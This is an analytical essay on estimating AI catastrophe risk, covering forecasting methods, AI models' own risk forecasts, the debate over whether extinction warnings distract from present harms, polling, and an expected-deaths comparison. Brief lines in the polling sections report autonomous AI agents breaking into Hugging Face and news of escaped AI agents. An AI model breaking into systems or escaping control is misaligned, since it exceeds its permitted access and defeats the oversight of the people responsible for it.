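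Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

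If people think the danger depends on how fast AI improves, as most of LEAP's panel does, these mistakes are a reason to raise their estimates of it. They are not direct evidence that people underestimate harm, because they were mistakes about what AI can do, such as win a gold medal in mathematics.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the short-run questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the sceptical participants can claim that their short-run record supports their view.

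This was a weak test, though. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, so it was hard to tell whether skill was related to views on risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who gives every catastrophe a probability of zero will have a perfect Brier score until the first one happens, so success on questions like these can't show whether zero is a reasonable estimate.

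The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Their scores will differ by only 0.008 if he hasn't, but if he has, the experts will score about 0.83 and the superforecasters about 0.98.

### Predicting other people's answers

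For questions about the more distant future, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the median answer of another group. If two careful groups can't talk to each other, each group's best guess about the other's answer should be close to its own best guess about the truth. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard about 2100, and they can be scored without waiting until then.

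The method also rewards forecasters for sharing a common mistake. Someone who believes the risk is 20% but knows that superforecasters usually say about 0.4% can predict their answer accurately and go on believing 20%. Her reward would reflect her knowledge of superforecasters. The method could still expose people who misjudge their opponents, such as the XPT participants who overestimated how worried everyone else was.

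### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. To estimate how long a kitchen renovation will take, for example, they can look up how long other renovations took. The two sides in the institute's 2023 debate had different reference classes in mind for AI, and these lead to very different estimates.

The sceptics' reference class was humanity's own history of about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries without extinction. The rate so far is zero, but that doesn't make extinction impossible. We can allow for this with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one to the number of events and two to the number of trials. The result is (0 + 1) / (3,000 + 2), or about 0.03% per century.

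Laplace's rule can also be applied to inventions instead of centuries, counting those that serious people feared might end humanity, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If there have been ten and none has done so, the rule gives a 1/12 chance, or 8.3%, that the next one will. This is 250 times the estimate from centuries, and it depends on who makes the list. A stricter list of five would give 14%, and a looser one of a hundred would give 1%.

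The worried group preferred a comparison with the large animals that died out after humans arrived. North America lost roughly 70% of its types of large mammal around that time, so this comparison suggests a figure of about 70%. But the figure depends on the continent. Africa, where large animals had lived alongside humans for far longer, lost a much smaller share. Scientists still disagree about how much of the loss was due to the climate.

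All three classes have obvious faults. The 3,000 centuries contained volcanoes and asteroids but no AI. The inventions mostly couldn't act on their own. The mammoths did not design the hunters, and couldn't test them first or switch them off. A forecaster who combines the classes has to decide how much weight to give each. If she gives the animals 10% of the weight, they add seven percentage points to her forecast, and at 1% they add 0.7. She can't work out the right weight from the past cases, so using reference classes makes the disagreement easier to see but doesn't settle it.

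### Percentages or odds

After choosing a reference class, a forecaster must still turn a vague sense of danger into a number, and the form of the question can change that number enormously. In the XPT team's experiment with members of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered in percentages. Among people who saw examples of rare events and answered in odds, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

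The estimate of 1 in 15 million is also hard to believe, so it doesn't show that percentages inflate people's real estimate. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction per century from natural causes. People who answered in odds gave a figure about 1,500 times lower than that, and the natural rate doesn't include any danger from nuclear weapons or AI. The examples seem to have pulled their answers too far down.

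The experiment also changed two things at once, since the second group got both a new format and a list of examples. To separate the effects, researchers could show some people rare events in percentages and show others common events in odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

The effect is probably smaller for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If a change of format lowered their median forecast for extinction from AI by a factor of only 100, it would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 26,000.

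### Combining several forecasts

There are also several reasonable ways to combine individual forecasts. If five forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%, the mean is 10.5% and the median is 2%.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1/9. It then multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability, which here is 1.5%. The three methods also react differently when one forecaster changes her mind:

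| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 40% | 10.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| The lowest falls to 0.0001% | 10.5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| The highest rises to 90% | 20.5% | 2% | 2.5% |

The mean barely changes if the least worried forecaster lowers her estimate from one in 10,000 to one in a million, but the geometric mean of odds falls by more than half. If she gave exactly zero, as some superforecasters did in the XPT, the geometric mean would be zero regardless of the other forecasts.

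Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, pooled estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for the danger from accidental biological or chemical disasters and got 2.6%. A plain average would have been 4.3%. The choice of averaging method can matter even more when the estimates are further apart. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI and argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In the discussion under *Dissolving AI risk*, a critic thought the essay was much too confident in its choice of geometric means, and Bates agreed that there was a reasonable argument for simple means too.

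The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks each of the five forecasters is equally likely to have the correct probability. A one-in-five chance that the true risk is 40% adds eight percentage points to the mean, however low the other four forecasts are. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if each forecaster has separate evidence, so that a very confident "no" should lower the combined estimate a lot. But with rare disasters, the difference between one in 10,000 and one in a million may only reflect how a forecaster writes small numbers, as the experiment with odds suggests. For calculating expected harm, it seems safer to use the mean and state how much of it comes from the highest forecast.

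### Forecasts by AI models

AI models can now produce such forecasts in minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) on 11 September 2026 to collect them. The dashboard uses the four highest-scoring models on an index of AI ability, with no more than one from each family, and reports their median. These are the first results for a global catastrophe in which AI is the immediate cause, next to the median answers of LEAP's experts:

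| Deadline | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so three of the models gave at least 4.5%, and Opus 5 was the outlier. The other two models were also made by Anthropic and OpenAI, so these are not four independent forecasts, and the result could shift when a new model replaces one of them. Harford, writing a little later, gives the 2050 figure as less than 5%.

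AIRO also has forecasts for smaller disasters. Each level of harm can be reached through deaths, illness or economic damage, and one level is set at 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. This implies $2.2 million per death, compared with $2 billion per death in LEAP's question about major harm events. A good record on these questions would be encouraging, but a global catastrophe would involve 8,000 times as many deaths.

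The Forecasting Research Institute trusts the models mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) found superforecasters still ahead of the best model. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

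Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds several objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but its points are mostly about facts that anyone can check.

The institute points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates. They normally work in teams, which tend to be more accurate, and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The AI systems have answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for question difficulty to compare the two groups. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

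Good Judgment also complains that some of the market questions need little judgement, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters expect AI to pass the benchmark by 2028, earlier than other groups do, but many doubt that this would mean much. One superforecaster noted that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck.

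The most important objection is that forecasters may be copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench shows participants a recent market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how much forecasters improve on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. The superforecasters had also seen it, so they and Cassi's system may be equally good at making small improvements to other people's estimates.

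Without a market price, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it. These systems are simpler than the leading entries, but the size of the difference is a reason for caution about forecasts made without a price. No busy market sets a price for the chance that AI kills 800 million people by 2050. The closest substitute is the surveys and expert opinions that the models have read.

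Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found signs that models draw on existing surveys and forecasts. He put AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers who answered the same question in 2023. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements, and that AI systems may give people the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist.

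Having many models doesn't solve this problem. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 241 would be about as informative as the average of two independent forecasts.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. Expensive models are usually more capable, so their higher estimates may be more accurate. But newer models also tend to be more capable, and they did not give higher estimates than older ones. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best estimate, although it raised the top of its plausible range.

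AI systems may be especially bad at forecasting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, however, argues that nobody has tested this rigorously enough to rule out luck or leaked answers. Astral Codex Ten also reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year.

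Some experts attribute this to bad luck on a single trend that all the questions depend on. Others suspect that starting from past rates and adjusting slightly, which works well in most fields, works badly for AI. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say that telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because the model raises all its AI forecasts without working out what the assumption implies.

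Models also did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. AIRO relies on conditional forecasts for its estimate that the risk by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high, or about 0.67%, if AI improves faster over six months than the models forecast. No AI forecaster has existed long enough to have a record on forecasts that reach decades ahead. AIRO's figures for 2050 and 2100 are therefore a cheap and regular source of opinion, but ForecastBench can't show that they are more accurate than LEAP's.

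### Whether to give a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe the numbers as speculation made to look rigorous through "pseudo-quantification". A probability can come from a record of similar cases, as with car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as with the path of an asteroid. AI extinction has neither, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they have no knowledge or evidence that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

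Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that averaging many such hunches only produces another baseless number. She points out that aviation safety figures rest on more than a century of crash records, and that AI extinction has no equivalent. With no method to inspect, the public has to trust the reputation of the expert who gives a figure.

Harford's objection is different because it would apply even to accurate forecasts. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The company never seriously asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't have prevented a bad strategy. Similarly, someone could know that the chance of an AI catastrophe is exactly 3% and still not know whether to guard against a virus, a coup or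 a cyberattack. Harford also thinks people often make predictions to attract attention or start a conversation, with little interest in making better decisions.

The checks in this section support much of this criticism. Changing the reference class moved an estimate from 0.03% to 70%, changing the format moved one by a factor of 750,000, and five fixed opinions gave anything from 1.5% to 10.5%. But the evidence does rule out some extreme estimates, though it leaves a very wide range between them. An estimate of 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes conflicts with what we know about other species, and someone who gives a 50% chance of disaster every year will soon be shown to be too pessimistic.

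*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends using probabilities for rare and unique events. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus when she wrote it, argues that numbers make people accountable, because others can track who usually gets AI progress right, and that numbers work best alongside scenarios and descriptions in words. This partly answers Harford, since a scenario can describe the virus or the coup while the probability indicates how seriously to take it. The accountability argument is good for questions that resolve within a few years but much weaker for extinction, as the XPT's results show.

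A stronger reply is that governments can't avoid acting on some estimate of the risk. Suppose a safeguard would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. Counting only money, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%, because half of 0.2% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if she refuses to discuss probabilities. If she had to state her estimate, other people could at least ask where it came from.

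Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They had written that restrictive policies were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Englander replied that if forecasts of the risk are unreliable, nobody can be confident in that claim either. He agreed that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

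This reply doesn't justify precise figures, because the minister needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 0.2%. She might also reject the safeguard because she doubts it would work. If credible estimates ran from 1% to 20%, she could buy it without deciding between them. If they run from 0.01% to 10%, as they easily might for AI, she can't decide from the estimates alone and will have to look for measures that are worth adopting even at the low end. Better tracking of disease outbreaks might qualify, because it would save lives even if nobody ever used AI to make a weapon. A long ban on training more capable models probably would not, so the case for one depends much more on a probability that nobody can check.

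## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

Warnings about extinction could do harm however likely extinction is. Many critics of the AI industry say the warnings make people care less about the damage AI is already doing, or leave less money and political time for dealing with it. Testing this causal claim means estimating how much attention fraud victims or wrongly arrested people would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

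### The charge and a philosopher's reply

Some specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried, before ChatGPT was released, that talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms. The complaint became common in 2023, after the heads of several AI companies and many scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That June, the editors of the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

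*Attention on existential risk from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) collects similar statements from the same year. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, spoke of a "ghost story" that hijacks attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also complained that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems, though his company stood to lose from strict rules on advanced models.

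Later critics have mostly repeated the charge. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that companies talk about extinction to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they cause now. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. The article adds that people in rich countries decide which risks matter most, and that misinformation had done damage in Kenya before chatbots arrived.

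The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). His title is a slogan for the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the chance was about one in 100. Price suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the chance of extinction that people should accept from AI. He argues that *Nature*'s editors would have needed to be extremely sure of themselves to dismiss the danger, and he doubts that they had the expertise.

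This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ignore extinction altogether, but a weaker one to the charge of distraction, because someone can agree that extinction deserves study and still think it gets too much news coverage. Price accepts that time and money are limited. He recommends working on both kinds of risk together, since the same institutions will have to regulate both. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument that present harms can raise later risks supports his recommendation. But we can't tell from his rule whether attention to one harm reduces attention to another.

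### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individual readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each person read either five headlines with their opening lines or none. The headlines were about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

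Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, or how large the impact would be. These are the effects of the extinction headlines, compared with no headlines:

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
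| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, three or four of the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi registered in advance would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, even if the headlines had no effect.

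The headlines made people more worried about existential risks and, in February, slightly more worried about immediate ones too. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and didn't reappear in June. The June figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely among Americans. But half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the headlines may have had a different effect in Britain.

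The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same, although extinction would kill everyone. Perhaps they were rating how much each problem bothered them.

Some readers have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes says more carefully in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

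Participants read only five headlines, and by 2024 many had probably seen a year of news stories about extinction. If those stories had already changed their priorities, the group that read nothing would have been affected too, and the experiment would not detect the change. Readers can also worry more about extinction and present harms at the same time, but front-page space and legislative time are limited, so devoting more of either to extinction leaves less for harms such as fraud.

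### Budgets, newsrooms and legislatures

Most critics are thinking of institutions like these. Swoboda and colleagues turned their complaint into a formal argument, whose main premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate the policy debate and call for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
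4. Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

A further premise links these effects to the conclusion, that talk of extinction distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.

Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the increase, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also think executives dominate the debate because those executives were already rich and powerful. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries had similar influence, and they usually played down the dangers of their products.

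There was little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future, either. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive publicly called biased and inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. Two anecdotes can't settle the matter, and the premise that companies steer discussion this way looks stronger now. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026 in which 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown. But the companies were also asking for more oversight, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are trying to avoid regulation.

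The premise about politicians has the weakest support. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. A year later he addressed both kinds of harm, signing one law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and another on companion chatbots.

Swoboda and colleagues call the argument "largely unsupported", which leaves open whether it is true. They admit there could be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. Their version of the argument also leaves out a simpler mechanism, described in an essay in the magazine Noema that Grunewald quotes. Institutions have limited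 attention, and people copy one another when they decide what to attend to, so distraction can happen without executives planning it.

Much of the evidence about institutions comes from Grunewald, who says he works in AI governance and leans towards the side worried about extinction. He notes that in the second half of 2023 members of the US Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference. He also found a case that looks more like crowding out, the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to address present harms.

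Grants to groups that work on present harms went up. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. But nobody knows what the foundation would have given without the talk of catastrophe. If it would have given $2 million, the distraction cost the group $670,000 even though its income rose. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so the 2023 figures may be too early to show an effect.

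Grunewald measured public interest with Google searches. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, and most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He admits his statistical model probably leaves out other causes of these changes.

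Search data can show what readers look for but don't measure what editors publish. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often has existential themes, but this doesn't show which stories the newspapers dropped to make room. To find out, researchers would need to estimate how many stories about fraud or bias would have appeared without the warnings, which is hard because AI coverage has boomed in general.

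Nearly all of this evidence is at least two years old. In September 2026, the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still listed the effects on funding, agenda-setting and regulatory attention as open questions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The experiments are decent evidence that talk of catastrophe doesn't distract individual readers from present harms, but the claim that it distracts institutions remains mostly untested.

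### How the public ranks the two kinds of harm

If fear of extinction had displaced other worries, one might expect people to rank it first. Politico and the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries on 13–15 September 2026, days after the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger. Between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI will destroy humanity, according to Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language news site. Answers ranged from "almost certain" to no risk.

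The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in the United States, 17% of respondents thought destruction almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these make 63%, but "moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. Without the people who gave that answer, the total is 37%.

The poll also asked whether developers should pause to reduce the risks, since AI is already good enough, or continue for the sake of significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Someone worried only about losing her job could choose the pause, so these figures don't measure fear of extinction.

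Two American polls come closer to a ranking. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, and even more worry about people using AI to harm others. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. But these questions compare causes of harm, not present harm with future harm. A future terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus would count as human misuse, while autonomous agents have already broken into Hugging Face.

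People also seem to want protection from both kinds of harm. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Similarly, experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues were about as likely to count disinformation among their top concerns (22.1%) as dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

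An older survey, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Both groups rated existential risks as much less likely than the others but more damaging, and voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did. Only 1.5% of the 8,000 experts contacted took part. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say their results effectively nullify the debate over near and long-term risks. That goes too far, because voters' opinion that both matter doesn't show that governments are dealing with both.

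Poll answers about extinction may not reflect settled beliefs either. In a YouGov survey from October 2025, 61% of Americans said it was likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% said AI was likely to become too intellectually advanced for humans to control (Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*), so at least 24% must have said both.

Opinion outside North America and western Europe may be quite different. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. Even within the West, 50% of Americans but only 35% of continental Europeans think AI already harms society, according to a nine-country survey reported in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026). Yet nearly two-thirds of French people in the Politico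 poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. Distraction could explain this pattern, but so could the wording of the questions, because it is easier to agree that a risk exists than that society is already worse off.

The warnings of September 2026 provide a rough test outside the laboratory. If they had distracted Americans from AI's present effects, concern about those effects should have fallen. The share who said AI was having a negative impact on society was 36% in August and 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, a rise that could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. News of escaped AI agents could have raised concern and hidden a small distraction effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

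## Weighing present suffering against unlikely catastrophe

People can worry about both fraud and extinction, but governments sometimes have to accept more of one harm to reduce another. For instance, slowing AI down might make a catastrophe less likely but could also delay medicines that ill people need. Nobody has a reliable total for the harm AI already does, so there is no single figure to compare with a catastrophe. But LEAP's panelists have forecast both the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity and the number of deaths from disease it could prevent, which is enough for a rough calculation.

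### A calculation from the panel's forecasts

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert gives a 2% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that kills more than 10% of people within five years. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so such a catastrophe would kill at least 820 million. A 2% chance of that is at least 16.4 million expected deaths.

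The same expert forecasts a 1% chance if AI progress is slow and a 5% chance if it is rapid, so rapid progress adds 4 percentage points, or about 33 million expected deaths.

Rapid progress should also save lives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts, deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 are 1.15 million lower with rapid progress than with slow progress. If that difference grows evenly from zero in 2026, it averages 575,000 deaths a year, or about 14 million over 24 years.

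On these figures, rapid progress causes more than twice as many deaths as it prevents. But the 2% is disputed. The AI models' forecast on the institute's dashboard is 6%, and the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate ended with forecasts of 0.12% and 20% for an even worse outcome by 2100. The table repeats the calculation with 0.1% and 10% in place of 2%. It keeps the panel's ratio, with the risk added by rapid progress at twice the overall risk.

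| Chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 | Expected deaths | Extra expected deaths if progress is rapid, not slow | Deaths from three diseases that rapid progress prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 million | 1.6 million | 14 million |
| 2% | 16 million | 33 million | 14 million |
| 10% | 82 million | 164 million | 14 million |

If the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, rapid progress saves about eight times as many lives as are lost, and if it is 10%, about twelve times as many lives are lost as saved. The two are equal at a chance of about 0.8%. The panel's figure is less than three times that, and changing the format of a question can alter an estimate by a far larger factor.

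### Weak points in the numbers

The panel's figures are medians, but calculating expected harm requires a mean. In the last two AI Impacts surveys, the mean was between 1.8 and 3.2 times the median. If the same is true of LEAP, the 16 million figure would rise to between 30 million and 53 million. Subtracting one median from another also gives only an approximate result.

The definition of a global catastrophe, on the other hand, could make the 16 million figure too high. Roughly 300 million of the people alive today will die within five years anyway. If those deaths count towards the 820 million, AI would have to kill only about 520 million more, and the 16 million would fall to about 10 million. But the definition sets 10% of humanity as the minimum death toll, and a catastrophe that killed half of humanity would count five times as much as one that killed 10%.

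The forecasts for slow and rapid progress do not isolate the effect of AI progress. Some of the extra 4 points of risk could come from rivalry between the US and China. If so, slowing AI without easing the rivalry would remove less than 4 points. The disease forecasts have the same problem, since a richer and more peaceful world might both build better AI and treat more malaria.

The calculation also leaves out most of AI's possible benefits. Around 1.5 billion people will die of all causes by 2050. If rapid progress prevented just over 1% of these deaths, on top of those from the three diseases, it would save another 19 million lives and make up the difference. The median expert gives a one-in-ten chance that, if progress is rapid, rich economies will be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050, which could pay for a lot of health care. But superforecasters and the public expected rapid progress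 to have less effect on the three diseases than the experts did, so the estimate of 14 million may be too high.

The comparison also depends on ending the count in 2050. By 2100 the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, so the added risk is 8 points, or 66 million expected deaths at today's population. If rapid progress kept saving 1.15 million people a year after 2050, it would save about 71 million by 2100, slightly more than the expected deaths. That probably overstates the lives saved, because even slow progress should keep reducing deaths from these diseases.

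### Whose losses count, and for how much

Even with perfect forecasts, people could disagree about the verdict because they value the losses differently.

Whether future generations count matters most for extinction, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would still leave more than seven billion people, who could go on having children. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent 100 trillion people from being born. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 100 million lives to someone who counts all of them, but 8,200 to someone who counts only the people alive now.

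The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. One reply is that someone who is never born loses nothing, because there is nobody to lose it. Another is that future lives might contain a great deal of suffering, so more of them wouldn't obviously be better.

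Discounting gives less weight to harms the later they happen. At 3% a year, a death in 2050 counts about half as much as one today. This barely affects the comparison between catastrophe and disease, because most of the expected deaths from both come late in the period, but it strengthens the case for helping people whom AI is harming now. The effect is far larger over longer periods. A death in 100 years counts about a nineteenth as much as one today, and a death in 500 years less than a two-millionth. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and their descendants will probably be richer, but it is harder to justify giving a death less weight because of its date.

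Some people give extra weight to the worst-off. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria mostly kill poor people, while a global catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone who dies of the three diseases is very poor, and so is one in ten of the catastrophe's victims. If a very poor person's death counts double, the 14 million becomes 28 million and the 33 million becomes 36 million. If it counts triple, the figures become about 41 million and 39 million, and the comparison slightly favors rapid progress.

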